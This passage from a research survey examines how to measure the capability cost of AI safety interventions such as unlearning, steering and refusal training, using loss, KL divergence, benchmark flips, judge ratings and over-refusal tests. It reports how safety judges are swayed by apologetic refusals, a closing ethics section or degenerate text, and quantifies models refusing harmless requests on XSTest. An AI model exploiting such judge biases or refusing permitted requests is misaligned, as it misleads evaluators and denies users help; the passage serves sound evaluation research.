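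They also used loss to check whether general damage explained their model's slow relearning. The model took 350 steps of further training to recover its biology knowledge, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method. But it was also slightly worse at general text than the filtered models, and a worse model may learn more slowly. So they repeated the test using earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had about the same loss on general text as their model. Their model still took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model, so general damage doesn't seem to account for its resistance.

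### KL between different methods

The doubts about using KL to compare methods go back to research on reward models, which are models trained to predict the answers people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised language models against such a reward model in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed the weights. Best-of-n sampling left the weights alone, drew n answers and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. A larger, fixed reward model stood in for the true preferences of people, and its score R first rose and then fell as optimisation went on. With d = √KL, the curves were

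best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)
reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d),

with α and β fitted separately for each method (this β has nothing to do with the exponent above). In the first formula, the gain is at first proportional to the square root of KL, like the square-root rule for small changes in the previous section.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to get the same effect. The KL of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL of only about 10. In reinforcement learning, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. They pointed out that some changes to a model raise KL without affecting the reward, and that a very small change in the right place can alter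 behaviour substantially.

Their question was how hard a model had been optimised, not how much ability it had lost, so this isn't direct evidence against KL as a cost measure. But the reasoning carries over, because a steering vector that slightly alters the style of every sentence would use up much of a KL budget and might harm nobody. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a reward model, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. That supports using KL to compare one method at different strengths, but it doesn't show that a given KL is equally costly for two different methods.

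Gao and colleagues also measured KL in the other direction, KL(changed ‖ original), and over whole answers instead of single tokens. The direction can matter a lot. Suppose the original model splits its probability evenly between two continuations and the changed model puts 99.9% on one of them. KL(original ‖ changed) is 2.76, because the original model often produces a continuation that the changed model almost never does. KL(changed ‖ original) is only 0.69, and it can never exceed log 2 when the original model's two continuations are equally likely. The first direction is usually better for measuring capability cost, because it is sensitive to outputs the model can no longer produce.

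### What an average over plain text can miss

Average loss and average KL divergence can both hide severe damage to a small share of tokens. If an intervention raises the loss by 10 nats on one token in a thousand and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by 0.01 nats, the same as if the loss had risen by 0.01 nats on every token. But the model now gives the affected tokens a probability about 22,000 times lower than before, and if those tokens are drug doses, the model is dangerous to use.

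Shilov and colleagues had a related concern about biology text, where a high average loss could come from a few tokens with extreme values while most of the text stays easy to predict. They plotted the loss of individual tokens and found that it had risen broadly. Before measuring, they also corrected for the artificially tiny probabilities that a model with deleted parts tends to give relevant words. The same plot for ordinary text would be easy to add to any loss budget.

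The choice of text matters as much as the averaging. The capability cost of Shilov and colleagues' method equals 5% of compute when measured on culture and history, but 38% on medicine and chemistry. In the CIR study, gradient difference did badly mainly because its training on computer-science text often failed to keep the loss on WikiText from rising. Training might have stopped earlier or later if the loss budget had been measured on other text.

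Some evidence suggests that the choice of text matters less when comparing whole models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast capability grows among open models whose base versions predict text equally well, and finds similar rates whether prediction is measured on code, web pages or mixed training data. But those models differ in general quality. A safety intervention targets one area, and its side effects tend to be in related areas, so there is less reason to expect results on one kind of text to hold for another.

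Measurements on ordinary prose are also weak evidence of how a model behaves as an assistant. This problem came up in a late-2026 debate about limits on AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of capability for AI companies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss after pretraining is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on the later reinforcement-learning stage, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and be helpful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, pointed out that in the published figures OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

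If later training can add that much ability without changing pretraining loss, an intervention might be able to remove much of it with little effect on the loss on Wikipedia articles. This is an inference, since nobody in this debate was testing safety interventions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that scores are hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens. This matters less for a capability cost, which compares a model with its own earlier version, because the two normally split text in the same way. It becomes a problem only when researchers want to hold interventions on two different models to one loss budget.

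Measuring on conversations instead, for example on the original model's own answers to ordinary requests, can still miss a serious fault. Those answers follow the original model's predictions, so the expected rise in loss equals the KL. Suppose a refusal-trained model now declines 90% of harmless requests that the original always answered, and the first token determines whether it refuses. The probability of each helpful first token drops to a tenth of its original value, which adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the KL at that position. If the model continues the answer as the original would after that token, the other positions add nothing. The average KL over a 300-token answer is then less than 0.008, so the model stays within a limit of 0.01.

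## Measuring the cost by drops in benchmark scores

A budget of "at most 2 points of MMLU" allows a safety intervention to lower a model's accuracy from, for example, 70% to 68%. Such a budget is easy to understand, and unlike a KL limit, it doesn't count a new preference between synonyms as lost capability. But it can understate the damage an intervention does, for any of four reasons. A lost point counts the same whatever score the model started from. Newly correct answers can make up for newly wrong ones. The test covers only some subjects. Finally, the model only has to choose among four options, which may not show what it can write unaided.

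### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on a test with four options. A fall from 70% to 65% is therefore 5 points out of the 45 that the model had above guessing, or 11% of that ability. *MuseBench* (2026) and *FactoryBench* (2026), two benchmarks that mix questions with different guessing levels, make them comparable with the correction

corrected score = (a − c) / (1 − c),

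where a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy of random guessing. The formula follows from a simple picture of test-taking. If a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, then a = s + (1 − s)·c, and solving for s gives the corrected score. Accuracies of 70% and 65% correspond to s = 60% and s = 53%.

Real models often have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question scores 50%, which the formula treats as full knowledge of a third of the questions. A model that knows nothing can also score higher than random guessing would. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a compressed model whose accuracies on three tests looked strong only because it gave the same answer to every question. The paper therefore counts a test only if the model clearly beats both random guessing and always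 choosing the most common answer.

A benchmark can't show damage to a model that already scores at the guessing level, which is 25% on MMLU. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports MMLU accuracy for six models under various steering vectors and strengths, and concludes that steering preserves general capabilities. Gemma 7B scored 22.0% without steering, and no vector changed its score. A model that picks the same letter every time would produce this pattern. Qwen 7B scored 46.1% without steering, and its largest change was 12.3 points. If that change was a drop, the model lost 58% of its margin above guessing.

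*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) used MMLU accuracy as a target instead of a limit, choosing settings for its WMDP experiment that brought it to about 35%. This compares methods at the same drop in accuracy. But 35% is only 13% after correcting for guessing, and few developers would accept such a model, so a ranking at that level may be of little use to them.

### Points or percentages

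For two interventions on the same model and the same test, it makes no difference to the ranking whether one counts points or percentages. For models that start at different levels, the choice can reverse the order, as in this invented example with four-option questions:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before and after | 40% → 36% | 85% → 79% |
| Points lost | 4 | 6 |
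| Share of ability above guessing lost | 27% | 10% |
| Increase in wrong answers | 7% | 40% |

The strong model lost more points, but the weak model lost a larger share of its ability. The corrected share is usually better for comparing models, because it reaches 100% for any model that has lost all its ability. Someone who relies on the strong model may still care more about the last row, because the model now gives seven wrong answers for every five it gave before.

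A drop in points understates the damage most when the model is weak. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) added a training step, meant to make the forgotten material harder to relearn, to fourteen unlearning methods on Llama 3 models of three sizes. The smallest model, with about 1 billion parameters, scored 48.0% on MMLU before unlearning. It scored 26.8% after RMU with the added step, so it lost 21 points, or 92% of its ability above guessing. For the 8-billion-parameter model, which started at 67.0%, losing 21 points would mean losing half of its ability above guessing. The small model can hardly lose more than 23 points, however badly an intervention damages it, because guessing scores about 25%.

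A limit written as "3%" is also ambiguous. For a model that scores 70% on a test where guessing scores 25%, it could mean 3 points, 3% of its accuracy (2.1 points), or 3% of the part of its accuracy above guessing (1.35 points).

### Answers that change while the score stays the same

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They studied compression, mostly quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Across six quantisation schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. When they pruned a Llama 2 model, removing more of its weights barely changed its MMLU accuracy but steadily increased the flips.

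Gains and losses almost balance, even though a wrong answer has only one right option to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. One form of 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

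For example, suppose the model originally answered 60% of the questions correctly. It loses 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 points from right answers that become wrong. Its wrong answers change on 0.132 × 40 = 5.3% of the questions, and if 45% of these changes are to the right option, it gains 2.4 points. Accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, although 5.4% of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same effect in published evaluation records, using 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on one test. The median share of flipped answers was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but answers still flipped in 128 of these. Singh also compared two versions of one Qwen model, compressed by different methods. Their scores on mathematics problems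 were within 0.6 points of each other, yet on 17.7% of the problems one was right and the other wrong. Two safety interventions that lower a benchmark score by the same amount could likewise have damaged quite different capabilities.

Flips reflect more than lost ability, though. They are most common where two options were nearly tied, so many of them are close to random. On MMLU, the share of flips had a rank correlation of 0.98 with KL divergence, and it has the same weakness when used as a budget, because both count harmless changes. Still, flips do partly reflect lost ability, since the compressed models with many flips also wrote noticeably worse answers in conversation.

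A stricter score would count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under several arrangements of the options. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes such a requirement to guard against lucky guesses. With four options, a model that guesses has a 25% chance of being right once, but only a 1.6% chance of being right in three independent attempts. A drop in this score would therefore mostly reflect the loss of answers that the original model reliably knew.

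Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found that none of the researchers had stated in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. Setting this limit in advance also matters for safety interventions, because researchers who choose it after seeing the results can set it so that any method passes.

### Damage close to the target

If each of MMLU's 57 subjects counts equally, an intervention could reduce a model's accuracy on one subject from 70% to chance (25%) and lower the average by only 0.8 points. Unlearning is likely to cause this kind of damage, since its side effects tend to be on topics close to the one it targets.

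In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) built a controlled test of this, called bioS. They invented 1,024 people and gave each one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. Every combination was equally common, so neither fact could help a model guess the other. They taught these facts to a small Llama model, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 people while keeping their majors. They asked about both facts in wordings the model had not seen in training.

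RMU and PINT, the paper's own method, both brought accuracy on the occupations close to the guessing level of 12.5%. PINT lowered accuracy on the majors from 99% to 97%, while RMU lowered it to 19%, removing more than 90% of the ability above guessing. Tuning RMU's settings and the layer at which it acts did not close the gap.

RMU pushes the activations for all text in the forget set towards one fixed random vector. If they all reach it, later layers can't distinguish one person from another, so the model fails questions about a person's major as well as their job. PINT only reduces the statistical dependence between the model's final activations and the next token in the forget set. The activations can still differ from person to person, as long as the occupation can't be predicted from them.

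This is a deliberately hard case for RMU, since the facts to forget and the facts to keep concern the same people. It also involves only one small model, and the inventors of the winning method designed the test. Still, it shows that a method can remove its target almost perfectly but also remove a related fact, a loss that no MMLU question would have detected.

Shkabrii and colleagues also applied PINT to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The small MMLU drop is strong evidence against broad damage, but weaker evidence that the model can still help a network administrator with routine security work, because such questions make up a small part of MMLU. An estimate of the capability lost to PINT should include a separate test of harmless computer security.

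Side effects can also affect behaviour that has little to do with knowledge. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) removed a Qwen model's refusals in one area of safety. The model's refusal score for cybersecurity requests, which were not the target, fell from 93 to 13, while its MMLU accuracy only fell from 71.7% to 71.5%.

### Multiple choice and written answers

Researchers usually score a multiple-choice test by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the options, so the model never has to write an answer. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether these scores agree with tests that require written answers. It compares twelve methods for unlearning WMDP's biology knowledge on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) and RMU had similar multiple-choice scores overall, but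 NPO did much worse on the written tests.

In a later version of the study, they repeated the comparison of these two methods on Qwen2.5-14B. Both had forgotten about equally well, with WMDP accuracies of 36% for NPO and 32% for RMU. Their scores on other tests after unlearning were:

| Test | Kind of answer | NPO | RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
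| MathQA (mathematics) | Multiple choice | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | Written | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Written | 14% | 45% |

If the budget were measured in MMLU points, the two methods would differ by 4 points, even though the NPO model could no longer solve any word problems. MathQA and GSM8K both test mathematics, so the subject can't explain the difference between their results.

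Answer length probably explains much of why damage that barely lowers a model's MMLU score can ruin its written reasoning. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) separates three steps between a disturbed model and a changed score: the model's probabilities move, some of its most likely tokens change, and some of those changes alter the final answer. A multiple-choice answer has one token that can change, while a written solution may have a hundred. If each of those hundred tokens independently has a 1% chance of ruining the solution, 37% of solutions remain intact. At 5% per token, 0.6% do.

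The disagreement can also go the other way. Fan and colleagues tested a method that uses preference training to make the model decline questions about the forgotten topic. The method had a reputation for preserving ability no better than NPO and its relatives, because its MMLU accuracy was not clearly higher than theirs. But on GSM8K and IFEval it stayed close to the original model. TAR, a variant of RMU meant to withstand further training, lost much more than RMU on the written tests, so judging by multiple choice alone would underestimate the ability lost in exchange for that added resistance.

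### Lost knowledge or the wrong format

A model can score zero on GSM8K and still be able to do arithmetic, because the scoring program counts an answer as wrong if it can't find the final number in the model's text. Singh ran two such programs over the same output from a small, unmodified Qwen model and got accuracies of 23.2% and 56.6%. An intervention that only changed how a model states its final answer could therefore lower the score by 33 points under one program and leave it unchanged under the other.

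Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of mathematics problems. After an intervention, 20% of its outputs contain no readable answer, and 70% of the rest are right. The reported accuracy is 0.8 × 70% = 56%, a loss of 14 points, though the model may be as good at mathematics as before. Researchers can distinguish unreadable answers from a loss of ability by reporting the share of unreadable outputs and the accuracy on the rest. This is only approximate, because the readable outputs may belong to the easier problems. Researchers can also put a few worked examples in the prompt to guide the model towards the expected form, as Fan and colleagues did when scoring written answers on the forgotten topic.

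Format failures still matter, since software that expects a certain format will fail when it gets another. A prompt with examples may fix them, but it can't restore missing knowledge. Format failures can also inflate the safety gain. In an example from Fan and colleagues, an unlearned model picks a wrong option on a WMDP question when scored by probabilities, but produces nonsense when it has to write its answer.

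### What a budget should cover

The damage caused by past interventions is a good guide to which tests a capability budget needs. Pruning hurt instruction following most in experiments by Orgad and colleagues, earlier steering methods hurt mathematics, and NPO hurt almost everything that required writing. A budget for a general assistant should therefore include a knowledge test, tests of reasoning, coding and instruction following in which the model writes its answers, and one test of harmless knowledge close to the intervention's target.

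Agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row, are worth including for the same reason as written answers. If an intervention lowers the success rate of each step from 98% to 97%, the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake falls from 36% to 22%. Agents can often notice and correct their own mistakes, so the loss may be smaller, unless the intervention has damaged that ability too.

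With several tests, the limit can apply to the average loss or to the largest one. Suppose method A loses 2 points on each of five tests, while method B loses 9 points on coding and nothing on the other four. B has the lower average loss, 1.8 points against 2.0, and passes a 2-point limit on the average, but it would fail a 5-point limit on each test. Programmers would prefer A because it loses less on coding.

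In an average, gains on some tests can also hide losses on others. In Shkabrii and colleagues' experiments on TOFU, two methods scored higher than the original model on utility because they had trained on retain-set answers that also appeared in the utility test. Shkabrii and colleagues' summary counts any utility score above the original as 100%, so a method gets no extra credit for exceeding the original overall. Capping each test separately in the same way would also stop a gain on one test from offsetting a loss on another.

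TOFU's utility score is a compromise between averaging the scores and judging by the worst test alone. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores (nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which gives low scores more influence than an ordinary average does. If all nine are 0.60 and one drops to 0.06, the ordinary average falls to 0.54, but the harmonic mean falls to 0.30.

A strict worst-test rule also has a drawback, because the more tests one runs, the larger the biggest drop will be by chance alone. It is probably most sensible to set two limits before seeing the results: a tight one on the average drop, with gains capped, and a looser one on the drop in each test.

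### Tests that have become too easy

Older benchmarks can still register severe damage to a strong model, but they are insensitive to moderate damage. A common model of test scores makes the probability of a right answer an S-shaped function of ability minus difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

If an intervention lowers ability by 0.5 on this scale, accuracy falls by 12 points on a test where the model scored 50%, by 3 points where it scored 95%, and by only 0.6 points where it scored 99%. By the same formula, a limit of 2 points on the 95% test allows as much loss of ability as a limit of about 9 points on the 50% test.

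The compression results of Dutta and colleagues fit this pattern. The same 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU, which was fairly hard for the models they used, but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. Larger models also tended to have fewer flips. They may have been more robust, or the questions may have been too easy to reveal the damage, and scores on one test can't distinguish between these explanations.

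Most of the unlearning and steering experiments described here used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, whose MMLU scores could still drop substantially. A 2-point limit was reasonable for those models but is much looser for a 2026 model that answers nearly every question correctly. Developers can tighten the limit or, better, choose tests on which the unmodified model scores well above chance and well below 100%. For the strongest models, these tests are increasingly long reasoning problems and agent tasks, which are slower to run and often have too few items to detect a 2-point loss.

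## Measuring the cost by judge ratings and refusals of harmless requests

Many requests to an assistant, such as drafting a complaint or explaining a diagnosis, have no answer key. To measure how much an intervention damages the answers to these requests, researchers usually have a judge model rate them. The judge receives the request, the answer and a rubric that describes each score, and returns a number.

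*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) used a five-point rubric for coherence. A score of 1 covers missing answers and random words, 3 means a reader can generally follow the main points despite flaws, and 5 means the ideas are completely clear and well connected. The instructions tell the judge to ignore everything else, so a clear answer with wrong facts can still get a 5.

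A rating can be calculated from the judge's token probabilities instead of a written score. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) took the average of the scores 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, Σ r·P(r). If the judge assigns 60% to 4 and 40% to 5, the rating is 4.4. This avoids the noise of sampling one digit and can detect smaller changes than whole-number ratings.

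### Turning ratings into a budget

A budget can set a minimum for the mean rating or for the share of answers that reach some threshold, and the two limits can give different results. Suppose every answer from method A gets a 4, while method B gets a 5 on 75% of its answers and a 1 on the rest. Both have a mean of 4.0. If 90% of answers must score at least 3, A passes but B fails, since users would find a quarter of its answers unreadable. However, a method that lowered every answer from 5 to 3 would also pass, even though the mean would fall by 2 points. Using both limits is therefore sensible.

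Either limit should be relative to the original model's ratings on the same requests. A fixed minimum of 4.0 would let a model that started at 4.9 lose 0.9 points, but one that started at 4.1 lose only 0.1. The mean also treats all steps on the scale as equal, although a drop from 3 to 2 may matter far more to a reader than a drop from 5 to 4.

### AxBench: gain and cost in one score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark for methods that make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The concepts are mostly harmless, so this is a test of control and not of safety, but its scoring could be used for safety interventions too. GPT-4o-mini gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: for how well the answer includes the concept (c), how well it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The first is the gain, and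 the other two reflect the cost. The total is their harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which counts as zero if any rating is zero.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

An ordinary mean would rank the broken answer in the third row above the mediocre but readable one in the second. Under the harmonic mean, the broken answer scores zero, as does the good answer in the last row that never mentions the concept. A method whose answers all have zero fluency therefore scores zero, however reliably it inserts the concept. Wu and colleagues added the fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well with fragments that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no sense to people. They also tried a single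 overall rating, but the judge usually ignored a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction.

For each method and concept, they tried up to 14 steering strengths, picked the one with the highest total on half of the instructions, and reported its total on the other half. Averaged over two Gemma models, prompting scored 0.89, their own steering method (ReFT-r1) 0.54, and a steering vector made by subtracting average activations 0.24. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many features, scored 0.17. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, scored 0.62. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's performance by using labelled data to choose and label the features.

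These totals compare each method at its own best compromise, so their costs may differ. Ratings of (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1) both give 1.2, but the first answer has twice the concept rating and follows the instruction less well. A comparison at equal cost would treat the concept rating as the gain and set minimums for the other two. Wu and colleagues come close to this by plotting concept ratings against instruction ratings at different strengths. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating of the steering methods at any given instruction rating.

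### Feature steering compared with prompting

Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, and measured judged coherence and benchmark accuracy on the same answers. The tool takes a description such as "be funny", generates examples with and without the behaviour, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguish them, and sets those features to new values while the model runs.

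They wrote 14 such descriptions and used 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters answered every question four times for each description: with no intervention, with the description added to the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. That gave 9,576 answers per model. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an option, and GPT-4o-mini rated the text for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour, each out of 5.

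| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, no intervention | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no intervention | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

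Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. On the 70B model, however, prompting did not lower coherence but raised the behaviour rating by only 0.02. The best method on that model depends on the minimum mean coherence required. It is prompting at 4.5, the combination at 4.0, and Auto Steer at 3.5.

Sprejer and colleagues ran Auto Steer only at its default strength, so even this is not a full comparison at equal cost. A weaker setting might have kept much of the effect with far less damage. They also tested only one steering tool and one model family, and did not check the judge's ratings against people's. The results are better evidence about cost than about safety gain, because most of the descriptions concern style, and the four they call safety-relevant (persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading) involve increasing a behaviour, whereas a safety intervention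 would usually aim to reduce one.

The averages don't show how much accuracy varied between descriptions. On the 8B model, steering towards "concise" left accuracy at 60.8%, but steering towards "educational and accessible" cut it to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. Some of this loss may come from formatting, since answers without the required tag counted as wrong. Missing tags were most common in incoherent answers.

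### Why coherence can't stand in for accuracy

Across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and correctness was 0.302 on the 8B model and 0.307 on the 70B model. Sprejer and colleagues take this to confirm that losing coherence predicts losing reasoning ability. The correlation is statistically significant, but with almost 10,000 answers per model, even one of 0.04 would have been. Coherence accounts for only about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in whether an answer is correct.

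The correlation somewhat understates the relationship, because a single answer can only be right or wrong, which limits how high the correlation can be. Average accuracy rose steadily with coherence, from 30–35% among answers rated near 1 to 70–90% among those rated 5, so very low coherence is a good warning sign of low accuracy.

To set a budget in units of coherence, we need to know how much accuracy a model loses for a given drop in coherence, and that rate differed between the two models. With Auto Steer, the 8B model lost 17.8 points of accuracy for a drop of 2.33 in coherence, or 7.6 points per unit. The 70B model lost 12.1 points for a drop of 1.05, or 11.5 per unit. If these rates held for smaller changes, a limit of one unit of coherence would allow about 50% more accuracy loss on the larger model.

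The rate could differ even more between families of intervention. An unlearned model can give the wrong year for a battle in a clear sentence, and a refusal can be fluent but unhelpful. The correlation in this study comes only from steering and prompting, so it is not evidence about such cases.

### Judge errors that favour one method

If a judge made the same error on every method's answers, the comparison would still be valid. Errors that depend on style are more serious because interventions change style in different ways.

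Apologies are the best-documented source of bias in safety judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as judges, asking them whether an answer was safer with or without an apologetic refusal in front of it. The right verdict is a tie, since any harmful content is still there. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the version with the apology had a net win rate of 97%. In comparisons between two different models' answers, adding apologies to one model's answers shifted the win rate by up to 15 percentage points. One judge, Command R, had the opposite bias. Refusal training and refusal steering both produce many apologetic openings, so most of these judges would overstate the safety gain from either method.

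A closing remark can have a similar effect. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a model answered a request in Telugu with step-by-step advice for an unauthorised deepfake advertising campaign. The judge accepted the answer because it ended with a short section on ethics.

The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defined verbosity bias as favouring longer answers even when they are no better, and tested it by padding lists with reworded copies of their own items. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) also lists this bias, along with a preference for certain emotional tones. But when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant made answers longer without changing their meaning, the judges' safety win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. Length may affect ratings of helpfulness more. If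 so, an intervention that adds warnings to every answer would appear to reduce helpfulness less than one that makes answers terse.

Degenerate text makes interventions that are too strong look better than they are, as in the steering experiments of *Chain of Risk*. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model once, before it started to write, lowered the unsafe rate on 20 test prompts by 40 percentage points. Steering over the first eight generated tokens as well lowered it by 65 points, the largest reduction, but the researchers rejected this setting because the outputs were repetitive and off-topic.

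### How well judges agree with people

Recent studies differ widely on how often judges agree with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

Narayanan found that the choice of human raters mattered even more. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters rated 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had also rated. For coherence, its scores correlated at 0.57 with the experts' average and 0.03 with the crowdworkers'. For fluency, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.03. The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so they weren't answering at random. But their ratings hardly depended on which of 16 systems had written the summary, which would make them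 of little use for comparing systems. A judge's agreement with humans is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the humans were.

A small judge can also be consistently wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters score 300 answers from a very weak model on a scale from 0 to 100. The 8B judge gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average of nine people's scores and were 23 points too high on average. The 7B judge's scores had a correlation of 0.34 and were 9.5 points too high. A judge that scores bad answers too high will understate the damage an intervention does.

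Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges and three human annotators rated the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning. The judges agreed with each other much more than the humans did, but each judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the human average.

Agreement seems to be better when the judge applies a specific rule. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge decided whether answers broke a stated rule, and its chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between people. In *Chain of Risk*, two judges rated the severity of safety violations in 80 samples and agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But one of those judges also gave the good safety scores to degenerate text, so a judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers may still misjudge the broken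 ones that a strong intervention produces.

Researchers who hold every method to the same minimum mean rating should therefore have people rate a sample of each method's answers, at settings close to that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 4.0 and the judge rates one method's answers 0.5 points too high. That method passes with a true mean of 3.5, while a method that the judge rates correctly has to reach 4.0.

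### Refusals of harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request is a capability cost because the user gets no help, even if the model could have answered correctly. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and the cost of an intervention is the increase in this rate.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. They cover ten types, with 25 prompts each, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), fictional settings such as video games, and questions about history. Another 200 prompts have similar wording but are harmful, to catch models that answer everything. Röttger and colleagues read each answer and classed it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, where the model both refuses and helps.

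Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts when it ran with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Without the system prompt, the same weights fully refused 14%. A developer should therefore measure over-refusal with the system prompt that users will actually get. An early Mistral model fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts, so a low refusal rate is hard to interpret without a measure of safety.

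Refusal training can leave a model's MMLU score nearly unchanged and still make it refuse many more of the harmless requests in XSTest. MMLU scores usually come from option probabilities, so the model has no opportunity to refuse, and few exam questions sound like harmful requests. The training mainly changes whether the model answers, which a knowledge test barely measures. Refusal steering can show the same pattern. In *ALTSTEER*, a method called SafeSwitch cut a Qwen model's compliance on XSTest from 96.8% to 74.4%, while its accuracy on mathematics word problems fell by less than one percentage point.

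XSTest can also exaggerate the effect on ordinary users, because its prompts are meant to provoke refusals. If one real request in 200 resembles them, a 20-point rise in refusals on XSTest means the model refuses about an additional 0.1% of all requests. The increase could be much larger for someone who writes crime novels or teaches chemistry.

The result also depends on how the instructions treat polite refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites research in which users generally preferred refusals that gave reasons and alternatives over bare refusals, but such an answer is still a failure if the request was harmless. Röttger and colleagues count a reply that only suggests decorating a piñata instead of smashing it as a full refusal. On the five-point severity scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the same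 reply would score a 2, one step from full compliance, if the judge considered the alternative useful. Counting partial refusals raises Llama 2's refusal rate without the system prompt from 14% to almost 30%, so the model would meet a 20% limit only if partial refusals were excluded.

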